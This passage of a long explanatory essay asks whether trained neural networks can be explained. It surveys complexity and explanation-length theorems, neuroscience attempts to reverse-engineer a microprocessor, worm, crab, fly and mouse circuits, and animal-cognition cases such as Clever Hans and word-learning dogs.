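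Solutions to the local questions are quick to check, so researchers can also translate these questions into satisfiability, a standard logic puzzle that asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a formula true. Satisfiability is NP-hard too, but engineers have spent decades writing programs that often solve it quickly in practice. The global question has no such translation unless some widely held conjectures are false.

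Two of the questions in the table can be answered quickly. A researcher can find neurons that respond to dogs and not to cats by comparing activations on pictures of each. To find a sufficient circuit with one indispensable neuron, the researcher can remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back, which takes at most 1,000 removals for 1,000 neurons. This guarantees only that the restored neuron matters, so the circuit may still contain hundreds of others that contribute nothing.

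An automated method that Conmy and others published in 2023 works in much the same way, removing components whose loss has little effect. According to Adolfi and colleagues, this is why it sometimes finds interesting circuits but can't be relied on to find minimal ones. They also found that a few of the hard questions become manageable when limited to a small part of the network. Suppose a researcher suspects that 20 neurons matter and wants to know whether removing any of them, alone or in combination, would change the output. There are only about a million combinations to try, however large the rest of the network is.

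Even a perfect circuit finder would give only a list of neurons, and someone would still have to work out what they represent and why the combination produces the right answer. But an explanation doesn't have to start from the smallest circuit. A mechanic can explain how a car's brakes work without proving that no smaller set of parts would stop the car.

### Length against error

The circuit theorems concern the time it takes to find something. Other proofs concern the length of an explanation once found, and they make precise the claim that a large network can't be explained in a paragraph. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an AI system as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function g that imitates f.

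Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. The digits "01" repeated a million times have low complexity because a single line of code can print them. Most random strings of the same length have no description much shorter than the string itself. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount. No program can calculate K for every function, so the measure is useful in proofs but seldom gives a number for a real network.

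For an explanation of at most k bits, Rao writes ε_f(k) for the smallest error that any such explanation can achieve:

ε_f(k) = the smallest error of g compared with f, over all g with K(g) ≤ k

Raising the length limit k never increases this error. An explanation needs K(f) bits to reach zero error. If g is shorter than that, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x. Otherwise, f and g would be the same function, and the program for g would be a program for f that is shorter than the shortest one.

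This limit is weaker than it sounds, because the single disagreement could be on an input that never occurs. An explanation of an image classifier could be right about every photograph ever taken and wrong about one picture of coloured static. Rao's general lower bound on the error also applies to the worst case, so one wrong label is enough to satisfy it.

Giving up a little accuracy can also make an explanation much shorter. For example, a program might add two whole numbers below a million, but give a random wrong answer for a million of the possible pairs. A perfect explanation has to list all the exceptions, which takes tens of millions of bits. The explanation "it adds the two numbers" is only a few words long and is right for 99.9999% of pairs.

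The trade-off is severe for other functions, such as the randomly chosen ones Rao considers. Twenty yes-or-no inputs have 1,048,576 possible combinations, so a list of the outputs takes about a million bits. A much shorter explanation will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the combinations. Rao states this for explanations nearly as long as the list, but the proof works only up to about 18% of that length. A trained network lies somewhere between the faulty adding machine and the random list, and the theorem about perfect explanations doesn't determine where.

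Rao argues that the necessary length of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. He divides the space of possible inputs into a grid and records one output for each cell. With ten divisions per input, two inputs need 100 cells and ten inputs need 10 billion. But other forms of explanation may be far shorter than a grid. Rao's separate lower bound on the length grows only in proportion to the number of inputs.

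The same method gives more encouraging results when the explanation has to cover less. If each data point has 1,000 measurements but the data vary in only ten independent ways, the exponent in Rao's formula is ten instead of 1,000. An explanation that has to hold only near one input can be shorter still, and can be a single number if the output changes slowly enough there.

Rao also concludes that regulators can't have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error all at once. This follows from the theorem if even one wrong output is too many, but not if a small average error is acceptable.

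### Four conditions that cannot all hold

In May 2026 Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, brought the AI's performance into the calculation. They prove that these four conditions can't all hold together:

1. The AI works in a complex environment, where the correct outputs have no short description.
2. The AI performs well.
3. People can understand the explanation.
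4. The explanation is completely faithful.

Suzuki and Wang don't try to define understanding. They rely on one thing it requires, which is that the explanation must be short enough to read. A completely faithful explanation, by their definition, is one from which a fixed program can calculate the probability that the AI gives each possible output, as precisely as one likes. Their inequality, averaged over inputs x and correct outputs y, is:

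−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Q(y|x) is the probability that the AI gives to the correct output, so the first term is zero when the AI is certain of that output and grows as the probability falls. The explanation has |e| characters of at most L bits each. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output from the input, and c is the same constant for every AI.

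The proof treats the explanation as part of a code. Suppose Alice knows the right answer y and wants to send it to Bob, who has the question x and a faithful explanation of the AI. Bob can use the explanation to work out the probability Q that the AI assigns to each answer. Alice can then use a standard code that gives probable answers shorter codewords, so sending the right answer takes about −log Q(y|x) bits. Together, the explanation and the codeword amount to a program that produces y from x, and no such program can be shorter than C(y|x). A good AI assigns the right answer a high probability, which makes the codeword short, so when C(y|x) is large the explanation must be long.

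Suppose an AI has to recite a directory of a million random ten-digit phone numbers. The directory takes about 33 million bits, so an AI that recites every number correctly can't have a complete explanation much shorter than that. The results of a million coin tosses can't be compressed either, but an AI can't learn to predict them, so "it gives heads and tails equal chances" completely explains its predictions. The length of an explanation therefore depends on how much incompressible detail the AI has learned. This supports Lillicrap and Kording's view that networks are hard to describe because the world contains so many separate facts.

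The inequality is weaker for short outputs. A program can always just print the answer, so C(y|x) is never much greater than the length of the answer. For an image classifier with 1,000 labels, the answer is only about ten bits long, so the inequality hardly restricts the explanation. To get a strong limit on such a system, one has to apply the same coding argument to many questions together, as with the phone directory.

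Nobody can calculate C for the tasks that chatbots perform, so the claim that ordinary language is complex enough is a hypothesis. Suzuki and Wang support it by observing that no program wrote good text before large language models. They expect the development of AI to provide better evidence.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that complete faithfulness is the condition to give up, because engineers can't simplify the world, users want systems that work well, and nobody can read a very long explanation. They advise researchers to explain only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for the application, and regulators to assume that explanations will always be incomplete.

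Some people might prefer a long explanation that they can consult as needed. Suzuki and Wang also leave open how faithful a short explanation can be, which matters more to anyone who follows their advice.

### Rice's theorem

People who doubt that anyone can fully understand a network often cite a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It concerns properties of a program's behavior, such as whether it ever prints the word "dog", rather than properties of its code. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice proved that for any non-trivial property of behavior, no method can tell for every program whether the program has it. In symbols, let φ_p be the function that program p computes, and let S be a set that contains some computable functions but not all of them. No program can decide, for every p, whether φ_p is in S.

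The proof relies on Turing's result that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever prints "dog". To find out whether some program P stops, we could write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints "dog". The new program prints "dog" exactly when P stops, so the checker could tell us whether any program stops. Turing showed that this is impossible, so no such checker can exist.

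Rice's theorem rules out a single method for determining what any program does, but it doesn't prevent people from finding out what one particular program does. A program whose only line prints "cat" never prints "dog", and programmers have proved that much longer programs do exactly what they should. Researchers have also proved exact facts about particular small networks.

The theorem also does not apply to an image classifier, but for a different reason. The classifier always stops and has a finite number of possible inputs, so a program could in principle check it on every input. The obstacle is the computing time this would take.

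Language models are slightly more complicated because they produce text piece by piece and could in principle continue forever. But as Suzuki and Wang note, engineers usually set a maximum length, which makes the number of steps finite. An AI agent with unlimited time and unlimited memory for notes could imitate any program. Rice's theorem would then rule out a universal checker for such agents, but not an explanation of a particular one.

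In neuroscience, too, the result depends on the assumptions. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) uses Rice's theorem to prove that, under certain assumptions, no general method can reverse engineer a neural circuit. It also describes some standard computational systems that can be reverse engineered.

### From the theorems to trained networks

The theorems about circuits describe the worst case. Nobody would train the network in the proof about party guests, and a method could fail on networks like it while working well on the ones that people use. This has happened with other NP-hard problems. Chip designers routinely solve formulas with huge numbers of variables using satisfiability programs, which exploit regularities in the formulas that come from real chips. But the same programs do badly on formulas that come from modern encryption, which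 cryptographers design to be hard in the typical case. Trained networks could resemble either kind of formula.

Adolfi and colleagues (2025) accept that trained networks might have a helpful structure, but say the evidence so far is against it. Current methods often find different circuits for the same task, and many of these circuits don't match the network's behaviour well. One would expect these results if the problem were hard for typical networks, but crude methods in a young field would also produce them, so they aren't strong evidence either way.

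Faster methods continue to appear. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents CircuitLasso. The computation it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines in the model, so doubling that number takes about four times the work, instead of multiplying it by billions. If P ≠ NP, a method this fast can't always find the smallest circuit, but it may still find useful ones, which researchers can test by switching neurons off.

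The theorems about length similarly leave room for explanations that are good but imperfect, since neither Rao nor Suzuki and Wang prove that a short explanation of a trained network must be wrong about much. For many purposes, it would be enough to know the network's main steps and have an estimate of how often the explanation fails. That may not be enough for safety, where rare cases matter most.

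Complete access to a network isn't enough to explain it. Olah's list of networks' advantages over brains consists largely of things a researcher can read, record or switch off. These advantages remove limits that come from poor tools, but they don't reduce the number of possible circuits, so Adolfi and colleagues warn that people may have overrated them. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) reached the same conclusion about the circuits of cognitive systems in general. They proved that finding these circuits would remain hard even if all the practical obstacles disappeared, and that approximating them would be hard too. A complete map of a dog's brain would therefore leave neuroscientists with much the same search problem that network researchers have now.

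An optimist also has to give up hope of a method that is fast, works on every network and comes with a guarantee. A circuit that matches a network on ten million test pictures may still differ from it on the next one. To be certain that the two match on every possible input, a researcher would need to find a regularity in the network that makes the check short, such as a part that provably ignores most of the picture. The theorems don't establish whether ordinary training produces networks with enough such regularities.

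## What neuroscience has managed to explain in brains, and in a computer chip

The argument from the dog's brain assumes that nobody can understand a brain. Neuroscientists' progress is hard to judge because they have no correct answers to check their explanations against. So Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers already understand completely.

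### A chip as a laboratory animal

The MOS 6502 is a 1970s processor, and a nearly identical version ran the Atari video game system. It has 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electronic switches. A team of enthusiasts had removed the chip's casing with hot acid, photographed the circuits through a microscope and worked out how all the transistors connect. They built a simulation that gives the state of every transistor at every moment. Jonas and Kording treated this simulated chip like an animal whose three behaviours were the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulation ran too slowly for anyone to play the games, so they studied ten seconds of each one starting up.

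Engineering students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. Then it fetches the next instruction. The adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. A good method should lead a researcher towards this description.

In a lesion study, researchers damage part of a brain and see what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording jammed the chip's transistors "on" one at a time and checked whether it could still draw the first frame of each game. Jamming any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and about as many made no difference. Another 200 stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. Each of those 186 belongs to a simple component, such as an adder, that only one game happened to need while starting up. A neuroscientist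 who saw the same pattern in a brain might wrongly conclude that those parts were specialized for a particular game.

Neuroscientists also describe a nerve cell by its tuning, which is how its firing rate changes with something in the world, such as the angle of a line. Jonas and Kording checked whether each transistor switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned, with curves much like those of real nerve cells. None of the five they present as examples is directly involved in setting the brightness. The tuning probably arose because brightness and transistor activity both varied between stages of the game.

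Their analysis of the connections found more real structure. An algorithm that sorts cells into types by their wiring picked out transistors that store information, others that mostly turn a 1 into a 0, and others that control traffic to and from the registers. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups gave little idea of how the chip computes. Another method, which looks for regions whose past activity helps predict activity elsewhere, correctly found that the instruction decoder affects the chip's status bits, but in Pitfall it missed the influence of the accumulator, which holds results, on the other registers. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, two followed the chip's clock and a third followed its switching between reading and writing memory. These patterns were real, but an engineer would learn little from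 them about how the chip processes information.

Jonas and Kording had perfect data on a chip that has a short, layered explanation, and the standard methods still failed to find it. The failure was therefore due to the methods. If the same methods fail on a brain or a trained network, that is weak evidence that there is nothing to find. Jonas and Kording think they would have done better if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running, or had known to look for adders. Engineers work out how old chips function from photographs because they know what the components should look like.

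### Whether a chip is a fair test

One objection is that Jonas and Kording looked in the wrong place for the differences between the games. The same chip runs all three, and Donkey Kong differs from Pitfall because of the program on the cartridge. But in a brain or a trained network, learning changes the connections, so the parts under study contain what the system has learned.

*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* develops a similar objection. Engineers deliberately keep the layers of a computer separate so that the same program can run on different hardware, so single transistors are unlikely to have much to do with what is on the screen. Development and learning change a brain gradually and have to keep the whole animal working, which seems to tie its internal activity more closely to the world. For example, in 2005 researchers recording from epilepsy patients found a nerve cell that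 fired for many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all for other people. Surgeons can also cause vivid experiences by passing weak currents through the brain. Training adjusts a network gradually too, so on this view the methods of neuroscience should work better on networks than on chips.

Jonas and Kording accept that brains are slower and noisier than chips, do far more at once, and evolved rather than being designed by a small team. They advise caution about generalising, but see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains.

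The objection weakens the pessimistic conclusion, since a method can fail on a chip and succeed on a brain, but the warning about false discoveries still applies. A nerve cell, like a transistor, can be tuned to something without helping to compute it, and its tuning curve alone won't show whether it helps. Brains may also be harder to understand than chips in one respect. According to Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, nobody knows whether the brain divides into a hierarchy of modules as a processor does. If it doesn't, there may be no equally neat description for better methods to find.

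### The worm

The best test is what neuroscientists have explained in real nervous systems, starting with the most completely mapped. *C. elegans*, a transparent worm about a millimetre long, has 302 nerve cells. In the early 1970s, biologists in Cambridge bought a large computer to trace the worm's wiring from microscope images. They gave up on the computer after about two years and traced the wiring by hand, with coloured pens on photographic prints, as Gerry Rubin, then a student there, recalls in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. They published the full diagram in 1986.

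The wiring diagram helped biologists explain some simple behaviours. A worm backs away from a touch on the head and moves forward after a touch on the tail. Martin Chalfie and colleagues used the diagram to pick out cells that might carry these signals, killed them with a laser, and noted which response the worm lost. In this way they traced the path from the touch sensors through a few intermediate cells to the cells that drive the muscles.

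But nobody can work out all of the worm's behaviour from its wiring diagram. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) cites recordings in which the wiring alone poorly predicted how activity spreads through the worm. One reason is that nerve cells also release chemicals that act on cells they are not connected to. A wiring diagram doesn't show these signals, and it gives the strengths of the connections only roughly. More measurements can fill both gaps.

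### The stomach of a crab

In crabs and lobsters, a cluster of about 30 nerve cells drives the stomach muscles. One of its rhythms, the pyloric rhythm, repeats about every one and a half seconds in a lobster. In each cycle, a pacemaker group of cells fires first, then a single cell called LP, then several cells called PY.

Biologists can explain this order. The pacemaker cells fire in bursts on their own, and each burst silences LP and PY. When the burst ends, both recover and fire. LP recovers first because the pacemaker cells silence it mainly through synapses (junctions between nerve cells) whose effect wears off quickly, while they silence PY mainly through slower ones.

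Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated such a circuit to find out how exact its settings have to be. Their model had three cells, one for each group, and seven synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, giving 150 combinations of cells. Four of the synapses could each have any of five strengths and the other three any of six, giving 135,000 combinations of synapses. In total there were 20,250,000 different circuits, which took several months to simulate and sort.

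About four million circuits, or 20%, fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test, based on recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed if 15 features of its rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, were within the animals' normal range. The 452,516 circuits that passed included all 150 combinations of cells. Two of these circuits had almost the same rhythm, although every setting that Prinz and colleagues compared differed at least threefold between them. Only the synapse from LP to PY was weak in nearly all working circuits, as it is in real animals.

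A model can show that many settings would work, but not that animals use them. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of simulated circuits can settle how evolution and development build real ones. Later experiments support Prinz and colleagues on the main point. In *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010) linked living crab cells to a simulated partner. Cells of the same type differed severalfold in their electrical properties, but with suitable settings they could produce similar rhythms. According to *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018), many important properties of the real circuit vary two- to sixfold between animals.

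A list of every connection strength in one crab would therefore be a poor explanation of how crabs in general produce the rhythm. The account of the pacemaker and the two recovery times is much better because it is short enough to hold in mind, describes what the cells really do, and applies to animals with different settings. Marder reports that crabs cope well with large changes in temperature and acidity, but that more extreme changes make the rhythm crash, and the crashes reveal the hidden differences between animals. The general account can't predict when a particular crab's rhythm will fail, because that requires knowing that crab's settings.

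The simulations also give the pessimist some support. Prinz and colleagues knew every number in their three-cell circuits, yet often could see no obvious reason why a circuit behaved as it did. They show five circuits with identical synapses but quite different rhythms, because the cells differed. Intuition can evidently fail even with three cells, so complete information doesn't guarantee understanding. But they could still sort the circuits, find the one synapse that had to be weak, and check that finding against real animals.

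### The fruit fly

In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium, a group of laboratories, published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain. The diagram covers 139,255 nerve cells and more than 50 million synapses, according to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. Shiu and colleagues used the consortium's data to build a working model of 127,400 cells and tested it against living flies.

When a cell in the model fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of each cell it connects to, and the effect is larger if they share more synapses. A cell's voltage drifts back towards a resting level of −52 millivolts, but if it reaches −45 millivolts, the cell fires and its voltage resets. Whether a cell excites or inhibits others depends on the chemical it releases, which Shiu and colleagues took from earlier predictions. They adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse, and did not train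 the model on any behaviour.

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. A nerve cell called MN9 controls the muscle that lifts the largest part of the tube. When Shiu and colleagues activated the sugar sensors in the model, MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in 1 run out of 100, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

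They then bred flies in which a flash of light would activate one type of cell, and tested 106 types from the feeding region of the brain. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, and 4 of them did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, but always predicting "no" would have been right about 92, because only 14 types made the fly extend its proboscis. The 10 correct predictions out of 11 positive ones are better evidence of the model's accuracy.

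Earlier work had suggested that a group of taste cells called Ir94e cells attracts flies to weak salt solutions. In the model, these cells instead suppressed feeding, strongly enough to counteract a weak taste of sugar but not a strong one. Shiu and colleagues then activated the cells in living flies and found the same pattern.

In a second circuit, which controls antenna cleaning, two groups of sensors connect directly to the same cell, with 103 and 78 synapses. Only the first group strongly activated that cell in the model, and recordings from flies confirmed this. The wiring diagram alone would have made this difference puzzling, but in the model the second group also excites three cells that inhibit the target. When Shiu and colleagues switched off those three cells in the simulation, the second group could activate the target. They had not yet tried this in flies.

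Experiments confirmed 91% of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, or 84% without the 106 cell types. The errors had identifiable causes. One cell seems to promote feeding by inhibiting a second cell that would otherwise inhibit a third. The model missed this effect because all its cells are silent until something activates them, so the second cell was not inhibiting the third to begin with. Another cell apparently relies on neuropeptides, chemical signals that the model does not include. The model also leaves out hunger, which affects whether a real fly eats.

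Biologists can therefore describe much of the mechanism behind this one behaviour, from sensation to movement. *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit* traces a short path of three or four synapses. Lesions were more informative here than in the chip because the researchers had isolated a single behaviour with a known input and output, as Jonas and Kording had recommended.

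### The fly maps of 2026

The 2024 diagram left out the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, published in Nature in June 2026, maps the brain and cord together in one connectome, or wiring diagram. The brain has about 140,000 nerve cells and the cord about 20,000. Roughly 1,300 cells carry signals down to the cord and 1,800 carry signals up. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*, the study found that local circuits near the relevant body parts often control a behaviour, without a single command centre in the brain.

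A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with more than 166,000 cells, followed in September. Biologists can now look for wiring that might explain why males and females court and fight differently, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. They can't yet tell how much the wiring differs between flies of the same sex, because there are so few complete maps. The results from crabs suggest that these differences could matter a good deal.

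Such maps are easy to overrate. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly, and released a video of a virtual fly walking, cleaning itself and feeding. Eon had connected the brain model by Shiu and colleagues to a simulated body, but the model only selected commands such as "walk forward" or "turn left". Separate programs that could already make the body walk moved the legs. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that three simple rules in place of the brain model would have produced much the same video. Philip Shiu, now head of engineering at Eon, agreed in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the simulation was not a full copy of a fly.

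In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed that realistic behaviour can be misleading. They connected the wiring of the worm's 302 nerve cells to the simulated body of a fly, randomly assigning readings from 148 sensors in the body to the worm's sensory cells. They trained an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor cells into movements of the fly's six legs. The combination walked very much like a real fly, but all the learning took place in the added network. Brunton and colleagues think random wiring would have worked just as well as the worm's.

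Similar behaviour is therefore poor evidence of a similar mechanism. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that researchers should check whether a randomly wired model can do the same thing. The 2024 feeding model passes such a test, since shuffling its connections nearly always stopped MN9 from firing. People who explain trained networks also risk inferring a similar mechanism from similar behaviour.

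### A cubic millimetre of mouse

Mammals are much harder. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of about a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that handles sight. It contains more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers recorded about 75,000 of its nerve cells while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare what a cell responds to with what it connects to. They found that cells with similar responses are more likely to connect to each other, even after accounting for the distance between them.

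That general rule about wiring doesn't explain how the mouse recognises anything. The block is only about a five-hundredth of one mouse's brain, and many of its connections lead to cells outside it. Biologists have explained feeding in the fly, but nobody has yet used the mouse map to explain a complete behaviour. A dog's brain is far larger than a mouse's, and brain scans of dogs average over many thousands of cells.

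Biologists have explained particular behaviours in small nervous systems, sometimes well enough to predict the results of new experiments. The evidence from the four animals therefore does not support the claim that brains are impossible to understand, but it also does not show that anyone will explain a whole mammal's brain. Most of the successes so far explain simple rhythms or short paths from a sense to a muscle. None comes close to explaining how an animal plans or recognises a friend.

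### What better access changes

Most of the advantages that Olah listed for networks come from better access. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who studies the insides of AI models, described the difference in his interview with Mounk, *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*. He said that neuroscientists can spend five years on a handful of a mouse's nerve cells, whereas computer scientists can look at billions of signals in a network within minutes. The difficulty for computer scientists is working out what the signals mean.

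This access removes several of the obstacles that biologists met in worms and flies. The feeding model went wrong partly because it left out chemical signals and resting activity, and a network has no such hidden influences. Biologists also have to average over many trials, because a fly is never in exactly the same state twice. With an image classifier, a researcher can run the same photograph twice, change one activation the second time, and know that this change caused any difference in the output.

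But Jonas and Kording had almost the same access to their chip, and they still did not find the adders. A researcher with access still has to work out which groups of neurons belong together and what to call them. Access also makes false discoveries easier, since among millions of neurons some will match almost any pattern by chance. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding the smallest circuit behind a behaviour can be infeasible even with complete data.

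Access can help researchers find an explanation, but it can't make a complicated one simple. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner do not think this rules out understanding, which they say comes in degrees and draws on many sources of information. Scientists can still learn a lot about something from a model of it that is hard to grasp.

Brains may also be easier to understand than networks in one respect, because they have parts that do much the same job in every individual. The substantia nigra, a small region deep in the brain that helps to control movement, is in the same place in everyone, and other species have it too, so what biologists learn from one animal often applies to another. Nerve cells can't move their long-distance connections very far, so a function tends to stay where it is. Someone who practised hiding their fear from electrodes in their brain could probably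 learn to feel less fear, but not to move it to another region. Training puts fewer restrictions on where a network stores a skill. The skill may end up in one layer or be spread over several, and retraining the same network may put it somewhere else.

This advantage for neuroscience has limits. A biologist can find the LP cell in every crab, but the strength of its connections varies severalfold from one animal to the next. Brains also differ in how fixed they are, and the human cortex can reorganise itself to some extent after an injury. Stable parts matter less when researchers can spend years on the same unchanging network, but when a company releases a new model, they have to find everything again. How serious that problem is depends on whether networks trained separately tend to develop the same parts.

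Human memory may eventually limit both fields. The 2018 paper *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?* offered a rough calculation. Suppose neuroscientists know a thousandth of what there is to know about the brain. If their knowledge grew by 3.5% a year, they would know all of it in about 200 years. Even then, no single person could take it all in, and neuroscientists would probably still say they don't understand the brain. They might also keep investigating questions that somebody had already answered. The fly model offers one way around this. A biologist who wants to know which cells carry the taste of sugar can run the model to get a short list, then test those cells one by one.

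## How the behaviour of animals, and of dogs in particular, has been explained

Nobody has a wiring diagram of a dog's brain, so most of what scientists know about how dogs do things comes from experiments on their behaviour. These experiments can explain a lot, but they can also mislead careful observers, as happened in Berlin in 1904 with a horse that seemed to do arithmetic.

### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher, spent years teaching his horse Hans to count, spell and name the day of the week for any date. Hans answered by tapping a hoof, and he answered some people correctly even when von Osten was away, which seemed to rule out a trick. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes the tests that revealed how Hans arrived at his answers.

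Pfungst tested Hans on questions whose answers the questioner knew and on questions whose answers nobody present knew. When Hans had to read a number from a card, he was right 98% of the time if the questioner had seen the card and 8% of the time if nobody had. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 out of 31 sums right this way, and 29 out of 31 when the two men knew the answer.

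The answers were therefore coming from the people. Pfungst put large blinders on Hans, who then gave only 2 correct answers out of 35 when he certainly couldn't see the questioner. When he could, he was right 89% of the time. Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans started tapping. When he reached the right number, they relaxed and their heads jerked upwards very slightly. Hans stopped about a third of a second later.

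Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. If he asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent over until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14 times. If he leaned over to write a note, Hans began tapping without being asked anything. Later, in a laboratory, Pfungst played the horse, tapping with his hand while 25 people thought of numbers. All but two made the same kind of movement, usually of less than a millimetre, and hardly any noticed they were doing it.

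Observers had gone wrong because every correct answer fitted two explanations equally well, and more demonstrations of the same kind could not show which was right. Experiments could mislead too. Von Osten believed that Hans could hear the questions he silently "spoke" in his own head, so he tried blocking the sound, for example with ear-muffs. Hans failed 95% of the tests with the sound blocked and passed all 28 in which von Osten thought Hans could hear him. When Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans sometimes answered correctly with his ears covered. Pfungst concluded that von Osten's own expectations had produced the result.

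Pfungst's explanation is at Marr's algorithmic level. Hans started tapping when the questioner leaned forward and stopped when the questioner raised his head. This account is short, lets anyone control the horse, and explains his mistakes. Hans was often wrong by exactly one because the questioner's head moved slightly too early or too late, though admirers took these errors for slips in his arithmetic. The account doesn't explain how the horse's eyes and brain detected such small movements. Von Osten had trained Hans very well, but he was wrong about what he had taught him.

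### Morgan's canon

The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had already proposed a rule against such mistakes in *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894). Under this rule, known as Morgan's canon, nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one is enough. Morgan's fox terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head, and Morgan had watched him learn to do it. Tony liked to put his head between the railings and look out at the road, and one day he happened to do so under the latch. It took him about three weeks to learn to go straight to the right place. A visitor who hadn't seen him learn might have thought that he understood latches.

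The canon would have protected von Osten, but it can lead to the opposite mistake of refusing to recognise humanlike traits in animals that have them. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word "anthropodenial" for this refusal. An explanation isn't more likely to be true just because it uses only lower faculties. The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick argued in *Doing Away with Morgan's Canon* (2008) that researchers should accept whichever explanation the evidence supports, and suspend judgement if it doesn't favour any. Morgan later added that his rule allows an explanation that uses a higher faculty when there is independent evidence that the animal has that faculty.

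An explanation that relies on lower mental processes may not be simpler. An animal that has learned thousands of separate habits can behave much like one that has learned a few general rules, and the rules may be easier to describe. In Robert Lucky's IEEE Spectrum column, an acquaintance dismisses dogs as "just really good pattern detectors". People often say the same of neural networks. The description explains little without an account of which patterns the dog or network detects and how it uses them.

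### Dogs that know the names of toys

Rico was a border collie whose owners said he knew the names of more than 200 objects, mostly toys. Kaminski, Call and Fischer (2004) tested him in *Word Learning in a Domestic Dog*. To keep him from reading people's cues, as Clever Hans had, they laid out ten objects in one room while he waited with his owner in another, and he couldn't see anyone while he chose. He fetched the right object 37 times out of 40.

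Kaminski and colleagues then put a new toy among seven familiar ones and asked for it by a name Rico had never heard. He brought the new toy in 7 of 10 sessions, apparently because the other toys already had names. Four weeks later they placed each of six such toys among four familiar and four completely new ones, and Rico picked the right toy for three of the six. They concluded that he could learn a word from a single exposure, as young children seem to.

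The psychologist Paul Bloom objected that Rico might understand "sock" as a command to fetch the sock, not as the name of a thing. Pilley and Reid (2010), in *Border collie comprehends object names as verbal referents*, tested this idea on another border collie, Chaser. They had taught her the names of 1,022 toys over three years, training her for four or five hours a day. In 145 tests of 20 toys each, with the trainer out of sight, she always got at least 18 right.

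To answer Bloom, Pilley and Reid chose three toys and three commands, which told Chaser to pick up a toy, touch it with her paw or touch it with her nose. They had never used these commands with these toys. Chaser had a one in nine chance of guessing both the action and the toy, but she got both right in all 14 trials. If she had learned each combination as a separate habit, she would have needed 3,066 habits to apply the three commands to all her toys, and she should have failed on the new combinations. The evidence therefore favours the explanation that Chaser understood commands and names as having separate meanings, which Morgan would have placed higher on his scale.

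In *Vocabulary Learning in a Yorkshire Terrier*, Griebel and Oller (2012) raised a more damaging objection to the work with Rico. He could have passed the four-week test without remembering any new names, because only one toy in the room was neither an old favourite nor completely new, and he needed to remember only that he had seen it before. They gave the same tests to Bailey, a terrier who knew the names of more than 100 toys, and she passed. But when they put two recently introduced toys side by side and asked for one by name, she failed repeatedly. Rico may still have learned the names, but his test couldn't show that he had.

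More recent work suggests that some dogs do learn names quickly. Dror, Miklósi and colleagues (2026), in *Dogs with a large vocabulary of object labels learn new labels*, studied ten dogs with an unusual talent for words. According to Vetmeduni's *How dogs learn by overhearing* (2026), seven of them learned the names of new toys just by overhearing their owners talk about the toys to someone else for a total of eight minutes. Most could also learn a toy's name when they heard it only after the toy was out of sight in a bucket.

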